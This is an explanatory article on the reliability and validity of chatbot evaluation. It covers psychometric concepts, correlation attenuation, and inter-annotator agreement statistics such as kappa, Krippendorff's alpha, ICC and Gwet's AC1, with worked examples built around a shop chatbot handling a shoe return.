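# Validity and reliability of chatbot evaluation

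## What validity and reliability mean for a chatbot score

Chatbot evaluation scores programs that converse with people in text or speech. Users fill in questionnaires after a conversation, paid annotators rate transcripts, software compares replies with reference answers, people vote for one of two replies, and large language models grade conversations. Companies rely on these scores to choose a chatbot to deploy, and researchers cite them when they report that a new system improves on an old one.

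How far a chatbot score can be trusted depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the score would be if someone measured again. Validity is whether a number labelled "satisfaction" or "empathy" supports conclusions about satisfaction or empathy. Both terms come from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, where they were developed for school examinations, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires.

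### One conversation, three scores

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented exchange to work through the evaluation of a simple chatbot, one that matches each message to a known request and sends a prewritten reply. A customer tells a shop's chatbot that they want to return a pair of shoes. The chatbot replies that it takes this to be a question about shoes. The customer repeats the request, and the chatbot asks them to rephrase it. When the customer types "Returns", the chatbot answers that it cannot help with that yet and offers to connect them to a colleague at the helpdesk. After a wait of about ten minutes, an employee asks for the reason, learns that the shoes do not fit, and creates a return label. The customer says thank you.

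A common automatic score for fluency is perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is under a language model, adjusted for length. Lower perplexity counts as more fluent. The chatbot's sentences are short and correct, since a person wrote them, so they should score well. They would score just as well in an unrelated conversation, because the score is calculated for each utterance in isolation.

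The handover rate, which companies often call the escalation rate, is the share of conversations that the chatbot passes to a human employee. By this measure, in contrast, the conversation counts as a failure. A satisfaction rating could be high or low, depending on what the customer is asked to rate. The customer has a return label and may well give the whole conversation four stars out of five, but might give the chatbot alone one or two because the employee had to step in.

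Fluency, effectiveness and satisfaction are *constructs*, abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly. To score one, an evaluator first needs an *operationalisation*, a definition of the construct in measurable terms. Effectiveness, for example, could be defined as "the customer's problem was solved without a human employee". The *measure* is the procedure that produces the score, such as a count from the chat logs, a questionnaire or a rating task.

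Each step can leave something out. A customer who closes the window after the second misunderstanding never reaches the helpdesk, so the escalation rate doesn't include that failure. Braggaar and colleagues point out that a questionnaire item on the chatbot's effectiveness is also a problem, because some customers would call the handover effective help and others would call it no help at all.

### Reliability

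Classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the recorded score, T is the "true score" and E is random error, which is unrelated to T and averages out to zero over many repetitions. Despite its name, the true score is only the average that the same measure would give if repeated endlessly under the same conditions. If annotators consistently overrate long replies, their preference for length is part of T.

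Since T and E are unrelated, their variances add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to T:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. If star ratings of a set of conversations have a variance of 1.0, and stable differences between the conversations account for 0.49 of it, the reliability is 0.49. The typical size of the error, which psychometricians call the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), or about 0.71 stars in this example.

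Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, did this calculation for METEOR, an automatic metric that compares a text with a reference text. Across 17 summarisation models, the normalised scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.966, which gives an error of about 0.07. They concluded that a gap between two models smaller than this is of limited interest. This rule is lenient because, if the two models' errors are independent, the error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 0.10.

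Researchers cannot observe T directly, so they estimate reliability by measuring more than once. If two measurements share the same T and have independent errors with equal variance, the correlation between them equals var(T)/var(X). The kinds of reliability differ in what researchers repeat.

*Repeated measurement*, or test–retest reliability, means scoring the same transcripts again with the same measure. A program that counts overlapping words will give identical scores both times, but a language model that samples its answers at random, or a tired annotator, may give different ones.

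*Internal consistency* applies when a score adds up several parts, such as ten questions about satisfaction. The usual estimate is coefficient alpha. For J questions,

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If scores on the questions rise and fall together, the variance of the total far exceeds the sum of the separate variances and alpha approaches 1. A high alpha does not prove that the questions all measure one thing, though researchers often take it as proof. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the example of a test in which half the items reflect one factor and half reflect another, unrelated factor. Alpha is 0.35 with four items and 0.80 with twenty, although the longer test still mixes two unrelated things.

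A single star rating has no parts to compare. *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* describes one way to estimate the reliability of a single question, which is to correlate it with a longer questionnaire on the same construct and assume that their true scores correlate perfectly. The reliability of the single question is then the square of the observed correlation divided by the questionnaire's reliability. A star rating that correlates at 0.60 with a questionnaire of reliability 0.90 would have a reliability of 0.40. In practice the true scores usually correlate at less than 1, so the method may underestimate the single question's reliability.

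*Reliability between annotators* concerns whether different people who read the same conversation give it the same score; coefficients such as kappa express how far they agree. More annotators help. If the average of k equally good ratings replaces one rating of reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the new reliability as

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five annotators with an individual reliability of 0.49 have a combined reliability of 0.83. Researchers cannot improve the reliability of user ratings by adding raters in this way, because each conversation has only one user. Ellis describes a similar limit for a researcher who needs a child's parents as raters and cannot recruit more parents.

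Evaluators easily confuse an inconsistent measure with an inconsistent chatbot. The shoe chatbot always sends the same scripted reply to the same message, but a chatbot built on a language model may solve the problem on Monday and fail on Tuesday, even when the opening words are identical. An evaluator can test the measure by scoring a fixed transcript twice, and the chatbot by holding the conversation several times and scoring each new transcript. If scores vary only in the second test, the measure is working properly and has detected a real feature of the chatbot. A program that always gives the same output for the same input may still not be robust, and Braggaar and colleagues warn that minimal changes to the input can alter the results of systems based on language models.

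### The ceiling on correlations

Researchers usually test a new automatic metric by correlating it with human ratings. Noise in either one limits the correlation they can find, and the limit follows in a few lines from the true-score model. Write the human ratings as X = T + E and the metric as Y = U + F, where U is the metric's true score and F its error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they drop out of the covariance:

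cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U)

They do not drop out of the variances. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and the noise has inflated both of them. The standard deviation of T is that of X times √rel(X), and likewise for U and Y. Putting these in gives the attenuation formula:

observed r = true r × √(rel(X) × rel(Y))

Suppose the human ratings have a reliability of 0.49 and the metric is perfect, meaning that it has no noise and its true scores correlate at 1 with the true scores behind the ratings. The observed correlation is then 1 × √(0.49 × 1) = 0.70. A reader who did not know the reliability of the ratings would probably think this perfect metric mediocre. With five annotators per conversation, the same metric would reach 0.91.

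A metric can correlate with human ratings more strongly than two annotators' ratings correlate with each other. Two separate sets of these ratings would correlate at only 0.49, because both contain noise. A metric that correlates with the ratings at 0.60 exceeds that figure but is still imperfect, since its correlation would be about 0.86 after correcting for noise in the ratings.

One can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by √(rel(X) × rel(Y)). This requires good estimates of reliability and a lot of data. In a small simulation with realistic values from psychological experiments, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* set the true correlation at 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the correction is better used as a warning about noisy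 ratings than as a way to make a disappointing correlation look stronger.

Braggaar and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off in which human ratings are more valid but less reliable than automatic metrics. The formula shows why a score needs both properties. An unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything, including what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one may still correlate strongly with the wrong thing.

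### Validity

Most of the vocabulary for that second problem dates from the 1950s. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out four types of validation, each of which has a counterpart in the shop.

*Content validity* is how well the test samples the domain it is meant to cover. A set of test conversations about opening hours and delivery times, with none about returns, would have poor content validity for this chatbot. *Criterion validity* is how well the score tracks an external standard, called the criterion. It is *concurrent* if the evaluator measures both at about the same time, as when a shop checks whether annotators' ratings could replace a user questionnaire. It is *predictive* if the criterion comes later, such as whether the customer has to contact the shop again the same week. With criterion validity, the evaluator may care only about the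 criterion. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not mind whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on the block test predicts something useful.

*Construct validity* applies when no criterion is good enough to define the quality being measured. For example, nobody has an authoritative record of how empathetic a reply was. The researcher has to reason from a pattern of results, checking whether the score rises with the measures it should, is unrelated to others as expected, and differs between the groups that should differ.

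Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, sorted these expectations into two kinds. Convergent evidence is correlation between different measures of the same construct, so if annotators and users both rate empathy, their ratings should correlate. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between measures of different constructs, so empathy ratings should not simply reproduce fluency ratings. Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between maximally similar methods (reliability) to agreement between maximally different ones (validity). Asking the same annotator twice is near the reliability end, while comparing the annotator's rating with what the customer did next is nearer the validity end.

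Ratings often lack discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske cite an old case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. This is an example of the halo effect, where a general impression influences every separate judgement. Expert ratings can show a similar pattern. Xiao and colleagues analysed three experts' ratings of machine-written summaries. The same expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as different experts' scores for coherence alone (0.69 to 0.81). The experts may have entered much the same judgement in the form's separate boxes for the two qualities.

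Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, identifies two ways a measure can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means the measure leaves out part of the construct, as the escalation rate leaves out customers who give up. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something outside the construct also affects the score. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants.

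Reply length could affect a chatbot score in the same way. Suppose annotators rate longer replies as more helpful, whether or not the extra sentences help. This irrelevant variance is stable, so it is part of T. It can therefore raise the reliability of the ratings while making them a worse measure of helpfulness, and adding annotators with the same habit will not remove it. The attenuation formula can also fail to reveal it. If an automatic metric also rises with length, the metric and the ratings will correlate partly because of length, and the correlation will look like convergent evidence. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick concedes that this can be contentious. Length is irrelevant to a measure of factual accuracy, for example, but arguably relevant to a measure of thoroughness.

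Messick's larger proposal was to stop treating the types of validity as separate and interchangeable. He saw content, criteria and correlations with other measures as kinds of evidence for a single judgement about whether a particular interpretation of a score, and the action somebody takes on it, is justified. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the questionnaire or metric. A low escalation rate may be good evidence that the helpdesk will have less work but poor evidence that customers are managing to return their shoes. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score among the evidence. If a shop pays its chatbot team by escalation rate and the team hides the button that calls an employee, that changes what the rate means.

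One objection to this view is that it combines the question of what a score means with the question of whether anybody should act on it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply validity theory to machine learning benchmarks and describe a rival "correspondence" account. It treats validity as a feature of the instrument or its results, for example a causal link from the construct to the measurement. They regard the two accounts as complementary, but for practical purposes they follow the one that starts from the inference. On that account, evaluators state what they want to conclude, list the conditions under which the score would support it, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence allows. A shop that wants to conclude from a falling escalation rate that customers are better served needs to show, among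 other things, that customers who never reached an employee got what they came for. Someone would have to read a sample of those conversations. If many of the customers had given up, the shop could claim little more than that fewer people reach the helpdesk.

### Human ratings as a standard or as one more measure

The most common evidence in chatbot evaluation is a correlation between an automatic metric and human ratings. It is evidence of concurrent validity if the ratings are treated as the standard, and convergent evidence if they are treated as another fallible measure of the same construct. Braggaar and colleagues describe it both ways within a few pages. For Xiao and colleagues, concurrent validity requires a validated criterion, and without one the question becomes one of construct validity.

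The choice matters most when the correlation is low. If the ratings are the standard, a low correlation counts against the metric, after allowing for noise in the ratings. If the ratings are instead a second test of the same construct, the fault may lie in the metric, the ratings or the idea of the construct itself, as Cronbach and Meehl observed of any two such tests that fail to correlate as expected.

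The meaning of a high correlation also depends on how the score is used. It is enough to justify the score as a cheap substitute for ratings that everybody already accepts, at least on similar conversations. As convergent evidence it is incomplete, because a shared preference for long replies would also produce it. The researcher still needs some discriminant evidence.

The two readings also differ on whether a metric could ever be better than the ratings. If the ratings define success, every departure from them is an error. Cronbach and Meehl thought that a measure could become better than the criterion it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. They came to trust the thermometer over their own sense of temperature because it was more consistent and fitted better with other physical regularities. Similarly, the first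 intelligence tests were trusted because they agreed with teachers' judgements, and later came to be trusted over them. Without such further evidence, a metric's disagreement with people is no reason to think it better than their ratings.

Which interpretation is right depends on the construct and on who does the rating. A user's own report of satisfaction is close to what "satisfaction" means, although a single answer may be noisy. An annotator who reads the transcript afterwards is only guessing how the user felt. Users are poor judges of a reply's factual accuracy, since people ask chatbots about things they do not know.

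### Turn, dialogue and system level

A score can describe a single reply (the turn level), a whole conversation (the dialogue level) or a chatbot (the system level). System-level scores are usually averages over many conversations. In the shoe example, "Can you rephrase the question in different words?" is a reasonable turn, although the chatbot failed to complete the conversation. The escalation rate exists only at the system level, because a single conversation either ends in a handover or does not.

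Reliability has to be calculated separately at each level, because the differences that count as real vary between levels. Suppose satisfaction scores have a variance of 20, of which 4 comes from differences between chatbots, 12 from differences between conversations with the same chatbot, and 4 from measurement error. The reliability of scores for individual conversations is (4 + 12)/20, or 0.80. The reliability of scores for chatbots, with one conversation each, is only 4/20, or 0.20, because differences between conversations with the same chatbot now count as noise. Averaging 50 conversations per chatbot raises this to 0.93.

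A measure that is nearly useless for judging one conversation can be adequate for comparing two chatbots. Ellis calculates the sample needed to detect a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two group averages with 80 per cent probability. A perfectly reliable measure requires 42 people in all, and one with a reliability of 0.10 requires 388, a number of customers that a busy shop can serve in a morning.

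Averaging many ratings reduces random error but not bias. If annotators favour long replies, a thousand ratings will produce a precise average that still favours the more talkative chatbot. Evidence that a metric is valid at one level also does not show that it is valid at another. A metric may rank ten chatbots in the same order as their users do but fail to identify which of one chatbot's conversations went wrong. The average may also be the wrong summary. Braggaar and colleagues take up the computational linguist Ehud Reiter's argument that worst-case performance can be a better indication of how users experience a system, since even a rare complete breakdown may make it unusable. A chatbot that answers every question about delivery times but fails on every return can have a high average score and still be no help to customers who need to return something.

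## How agreement between annotators is measured

In the 1980s, researchers studying dialogue structure could support a claim with a few examples and their own reading of them. By the mid-1990s, the field was starting to ask for evidence that other people would make the same judgements. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta compared four ways researchers had supplied that evidence and found the resulting figures "at best, uninterpretable".

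One team had untrained annotators mark where each move in a conversation began, and reported how often they matched an expert, counting only the places that the annotator or the expert had marked. Other researchers reported the percentage of items that two annotators put in the same category, or pooled that percentage over all pairs of annotators. Another team had seven people mark the boundaries between segments of a discourse, and reported how often they agreed with the majority. On a yes-or-no question, that figure cannot fall below 50 per cent, because the majority always includes at least half of the annotators.

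Carletta's main objection was that all four figures ignored chance. Two people who label at random will agree half the time with two equally common categories, and a quarter of the time with four. If they both use one of two categories for 95 per cent of the items, they will agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, so a seemingly excellent agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than guessing.

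Carletta proposed the kappa statistic, which researchers in content analysis (the systematic coding of newspaper articles and other texts) already used:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Kappa is (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the proportion of items on which the annotators agree and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. It quickly became the standard in dialogue research, where researchers later also used it to measure whether a system had completed its task.

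Carletta warned that kappa values from different studies are comparable only if the studies used comparable units. The same judgements about where a topic ends give a different kappa if every word boundary counts as a possible place rather than every clause boundary, because nobody would end a topic at most of the extra places. Similarly, annotators who look for offensive content sentence by sentence will probably get a different kappa from annotators who judge whole replies.

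### Estimating chance agreement

P(E) depends on how annotators would label items if they were guessing, and statisticians have modelled this in several ways. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares the models on 100 utterances that two annotators labelled as statements or requests for information. The annotators agreed on 20 statements and 50 requests, so P(A) is 0.70. One annotator labelled 30 utterances as statements, and the other labelled 40.

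The simplest model, from 1954, assumes that all categories are equally likely. P(E) is then 0.5 and the coefficient, called S, is 0.40. But a researcher can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses.

Scott's pi (1955) and Cohen's kappa (1960) differ in how they calculate P(E), the agreement expected by chance. Scott's pi uses the annotators' pooled labels. Since 35 per cent of these were "statement", P(E) is 0.35² + 0.65², or 0.545, and pi is 0.341. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own proportions. One chose "statement" 30 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, so P(E) is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.54, and kappa is 0.348.

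Fleiss extended the calculation to more than two annotators in 1971. Agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs who agree. If two of three annotators call an utterance a statement, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. P(A) is the average of these scores. P(E) comes from the pooled proportions, as in Scott's pi, but Fleiss called the result kappa. Carletta recommended the same statistic, so "kappa" in a dialogue paper often means an extension of Scott's pi.

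Cohen's and Scott's versions differ in how they handle annotators with different labeling habits. If one annotator says "offensive" far more readily than the other, Cohen's P(E) falls and kappa rises for the same observed agreement. Critics have called this a reward for bias. Artstein and Poesio think researchers should use Scott's version to test whether new annotators would reproduce the labels, because differences in habit are part of the unreliability. They think Cohen's version is more relevant to how far to trust the items on which two particular annotators agree. They compare this to an investor who consults an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst. The two will seldom agree, but when both recommend buying a stock, that is better evidence than the same advice from two optimists.

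The choice rarely matters much in practice, and it matters less with more annotators. In a study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found no difference between the two approaches larger than the third decimal place.

### Ratings and continuous scores

Ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, assigns a penalty to each kind of disagreement:

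weighted κ = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed and expected disagreement are both average penalties, and the expected one assumes that the annotators label independently, each at their own usual rates. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two ratings. With quadratic weights, it is proportional to the square of that distance, so a gap of four points receives sixteen times the penalty of a gap of one.

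Artstein and Poesio illustrate weighted kappa with three categories: statement, request for information, and "check", which they treat as between the other two. Two annotators agree on 88 of 100 utterances. Six of their disagreements are between statement and request, with a penalty of 1, and the other six are between request and check, with a penalty of 0.5. The observed disagreement is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/100, or 0.09. The expected disagreement is 0.49, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.816, compared with 0.801 without weights. Different penalties would have given a different result from the same labels, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researcher states the weights.

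Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is a different statistic from coefficient alpha, which measures internal consistency. The observed disagreement is the average distance between two judgements of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two judgements in the whole data set, regardless of annotator or item. The researcher chooses a distance that suits the data. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and alpha is then almost identical to Fleiss's kappa. For numerical scores, the distance is the squared difference, and alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. There is also a version for ordered categories.

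Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and does not require each of them to judge every item. This makes it convenient for crowdsourced ratings, where one worker may rate five conversations and another fifty.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the usual measure of agreement for continuous scores, such as ratings on a slider from 0 to 100. It estimates the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items, which is how classical test theory defines reliability. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that the ICC is well established in psychology and medicine but less common in research on language technology, where researchers often analyze continuous ratings with methods meant for categories.

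The ICC has several variants. ICC(1,1) applies when a different random set of annotators rates each item. ICC(2,1) applies when the same annotators rate every item and represent a larger pool of possible annotators. It measures whether their scores match. ICC(3,1) applies when these annotators are the only ones of interest, and it measures only whether their scores rise and fall together. Replacing the final 1 with k gives the reliability of the average of k annotators' ratings. Averaging raises reliability, so if a paper reports "ICC = 0.83" without naming the variant, readers can't tell how reliable a single rating is.

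The table follows James's classification.

| Coefficient | Suitable data | Annotators | Allows missing judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered labels | Three or more, with equal numbers per item | No |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered ratings, such as 1 to 5 | Two | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ordered ratings or continuous scores | Two or more | Yes |
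| ICC | Continuous scores | Two or more | Yes |

### Correlation without agreement

Researchers sometimes report an ordinary correlation between annotators instead of an agreement coefficient. Suppose annotator A scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and annotator B scores the same replies 3, 4 and 5. Their scores correlate perfectly, although they never agree and B is always two points higher. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations are also perfect, because both annotators put the replies in the same order.

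For these six ratings, ICC(3,1) is 1, ICC(2,1) is 0.33, and Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is 0. They differ because ICC(2,1) and alpha treat annotator B's consistently higher ratings as error, while ICC(3,1) does not.

The offset's effect on rankings depends on which annotators rate which chatbots. If A and B both rate every chatbot, B's generosity raises all the averages equally and the ranking stays the same. If A rates one chatbot and B rates its competitor, the competitor gains two points just because B rated it. The offset also matters whenever the absolute score is important, for example if a company will deploy only chatbots that average above 4.

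### High agreement with low kappa

Suppose two annotators mark 100 chatbot replies as offensive or not offensive and agree on 92 of them, 46 as offensive and 46 as not offensive. The 8 disagreements divide evenly, so each annotator uses each label 50 times. The agreement expected by chance, P(E), is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.84.

Now suppose offensive replies are rare. The annotators agree that only 2 replies are offensive and that 90 are not, again with 4 disagreements each way. Each annotator used "offensive" 6 times, so P(E) is 0.06² + 0.94², or 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), which is about 0.29.

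Artstein and Poesio show that when two annotators use each label as often as each other, kappa equals the share of one annotator's "offensive" labels that the other confirms, minus the share of that annotator's "not offensive" labels that the other contradicts. This is 2/6 − 4/94, or 0.29, when offensive replies are rare, and 46/50 − 4/50, or 0.84, when the labels are balanced. Kappa is low in the first case because the second annotator confirms only two of the six replies the first labels offensive, even though they agree on almost all the harmless ones.

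*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chatbots that give emotional support over many sessions, shows a similar pattern. The language model GPT-4o rated the conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. For a chatbot that looked up relevant earlier sessions, the GPT-4o and human ratings matched exactly on 86.7 per cent of 30 examples, yet weighted kappa was 0.19 and the rank correlation 0.20. When a chatbot built on the same model received the full conversation history instead, exact agreement was 70 per cent, but weighted kappa was 0.57.

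Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a ceiling effect, since most of the human ratings were at or near the maximum. This is a good explanation. They also argue that the high exact agreement shows that the judge still captures meaningful distinctions. Exact agreement cannot show this, because a judge that gave every conversation top marks would also match most of the human ratings without making any distinctions. With 30 examples and so few disagreements, kappa is a rough estimate, and the sample contains too few poor conversations to show whether the judge can recognise one.

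### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

Statisticians have called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox since 1990, and some regard it as a defect in the formula. The statistician Kilem Gwet makes this case in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. Kappa's P(E) treats every judgement as a potential guess. Real annotators, Gwet argues, find most items easy and guess only on the hard ones, so only the hard ones can produce agreement by chance. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels,

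P(E) = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average proportion of items that the annotators mark "offensive". The formula takes an even split between labels as a sign of guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of easy items. It never gives a P(E) above 0.5. In the example with rare offensive replies, P(E) falls from 0.887 to 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91. With balanced labels, AC1 and kappa are both 0.84.

In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1, and AC1 from 0.75 to 1. One pair of clinicians agreed that nine of ten patients did not have dependent personality disorder and disagreed about the tenth. Their agreement was 90 per cent, but kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The researchers, who included Gwet, preferred AC1 because it was more stable and stayed close to the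 percentage of agreement.

Being close to the percentage is hard to count as an advantage, since the percentage was corrected because it could mislead. None of the ten patients received the diagnosis from both clinicians, so the data contain no evidence that this pair could recognise the disorder. A kappa of 0 is a fair description of that, but ten patients are far too few to show that the clinicians could not recognise it.

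*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) raises a more basic objection. If two annotators independently apply a label at the same rate π, the probability that they *disagree* is 2π(1 − π). AC1 uses this quantity as its estimate of chance agreement, so for a fixed percentage of agreement it rises as one label becomes more common, even though agreement by luck is then more likely. Two annotators who independently label 6 per cent of replies "offensive" would on average have an AC1 of about 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 of the pair in the example. The difference in kappa is much larger, with 0 for the independent annotators and 0.29 for the pair. Vach and Gerke also show that two raters who each say yes 90 per cent of the time, and agree as seldom as those rates allow, have a kappa of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76.

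Gwet is right that kappa's model of chance is unrealistic, because people do not guess on every item. But when one category dominates, a low kappa still suggests that annotators cannot reliably tell the rare cases from the common ones, which usually matters to evaluators. Artstein and Poesio call the low value "surprising" but "justified" for this reason. They also accept that most labels in such data may be correct. If 95 per cent of items belong to one category, even random labelling at that rate produces mostly correct labels. Such data may be good enough for someone who only needs most labels to be correct, but not for someone building a filter for offensive replies, which has to catch the rare cases.

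Publishing the four counts behind the coefficient resolves most of this problem, because readers can then see how often the annotators agreed on each label. More examples of the rare category would also help. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If 6 per cent of replies are offensive, the sample needs about 1,400 replies rather than 100.

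### Thresholds

Carletta's article also gave dialogue researchers a standard to aim for. It reported that content analysts generally regarded values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions. Both thresholds came from a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff, and Carletta repeated his caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on the purpose of the labels. Researchers adopted the thresholds more readily than the caveat. Several schemes for labelling what speakers do with their utterances reached 0.8 or more, including one with 13 categories (0.83) and one with 42 (0.80), and researchers accepted them as reliable.

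Medical researchers more often use the labels for kappa that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. The labels are still used for language models. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) applies them to agreement between a model and expert reviewers of child welfare records, alongside a version of kappa that adjusts for rare categories.

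The scales contradict one another. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch, "good" on Altman's scale and "excellent" on Fleiss's, but by Krippendorff's standard it supports only tentative conclusions because it is below 0.80. Sampling error can also make the category uncertain, since a result of 0.78 ± 0.05 includes values above and below 0.80. Showing that kappa is significantly above zero does not help, because annotators should almost always agree more often than if they were guessing. Vach and Gerke also argue against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, which usually gives higher values than kappa for the same data.

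Krippendorff became stricter over the years and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 guaranteed annotation of reasonable quality, and they suggest 0.8 if a threshold is needed. But they doubt that one threshold can suit every purpose, and they point to useful collections of labelled discourse with a reliability of about 0.7.

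The origin of the 0.8 rule supports that doubt. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace it to Krippendorff's remark that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. The attenuation formula explains this by showing how unreliable coding weakens the observed correlation. If both variables have a reliability of 0.67, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.20, which a small study could easily miss. Chatbot evaluators often use ratings for other purposes, and comparing two chatbots' averages works with far noisier ratings than deciding which individual replies to delete.

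### Random and systematic disagreement

Two data sets with the same kappa can differ greatly in how much harm the disagreement does. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation, so they knew the correct label for every item. They generated 3,000 items, each with one observable feature and one of five labels, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items, and tested it on the remaining 1,000. They scored the test once against the corrupted labels, as a real researcher would have to, and once against the correct ones.

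When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network's predictions matched the correct labels better than the corrupted ones. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship even when kappa was very low. Some of its correct predictions were counted as mistakes because the labels in the test data were wrong.

The results changed when the simulated annotators overused the rarest label. The network learned the overuse along with the real relationship, and reproducing it was counted as correct, so at lower values of kappa the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, it appeared at values that researchers considered tolerable, and when the relationship was weak, it could appear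 even above 0.8.

Annotators can easily overuse a label. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of "Yeah", which can express agreement or merely show that the listener is paying attention, and annotators may habitually choose one reading. Training an automatic metric on human ratings carries the same risk, because the metric can reproduce a bias in those ratings, such as a preference for long replies, and score better as a result.

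Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements before arguing over which coefficient to report. One check is to take only the items on which two annotators disagree and test whether their labels are associated. An association suggests a systematic difference, such as one annotator regularly treating rhetorical questions as real ones. Finding no association does not rule out a pattern, particularly if few items have two sets of labels. Calculating agreement separately for each category can also show which distinctions annotators find difficult. Artstein similarly warns in a later chapter that a single overall coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items.

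The simulation concerns what a machine can learn from labels, but people also collect labels for other reasons. Artstein and Poesio reply that agreement studies exist to find out whether labels capture something observable. A network may learn a consistent pattern from the annotators' labels even if the pattern is meaningless.

### Agreement and validity

If annotators applying the same guideline cannot agree, either some of them are wrong or the guideline does not suit the material. Agreement is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the labels are valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

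If annotators have to mark a chatbot's reply as empathetic whenever it contains an apology, two careful people would reach a kappa close to 1, and a program that searches for the word "sorry" would agree with them about as well. A shop chatbot that answers every request with "Sorry, I didn't understand that" would get a perfect empathy score. Kappa would probably fall if annotators instead judged whether the reply responds to what the customer seems to feel, although this is much closer to what most people mean by empathy. Artstein and Poesio describe the same trade-off between how sophisticated a judgement is and how reliably people can make it.

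Annotators can also misread a sound guideline in the same way. If its author meant "offensive" to include condescension and both annotators look only for insults, they will agree but both miss condescending replies that contain no insults.

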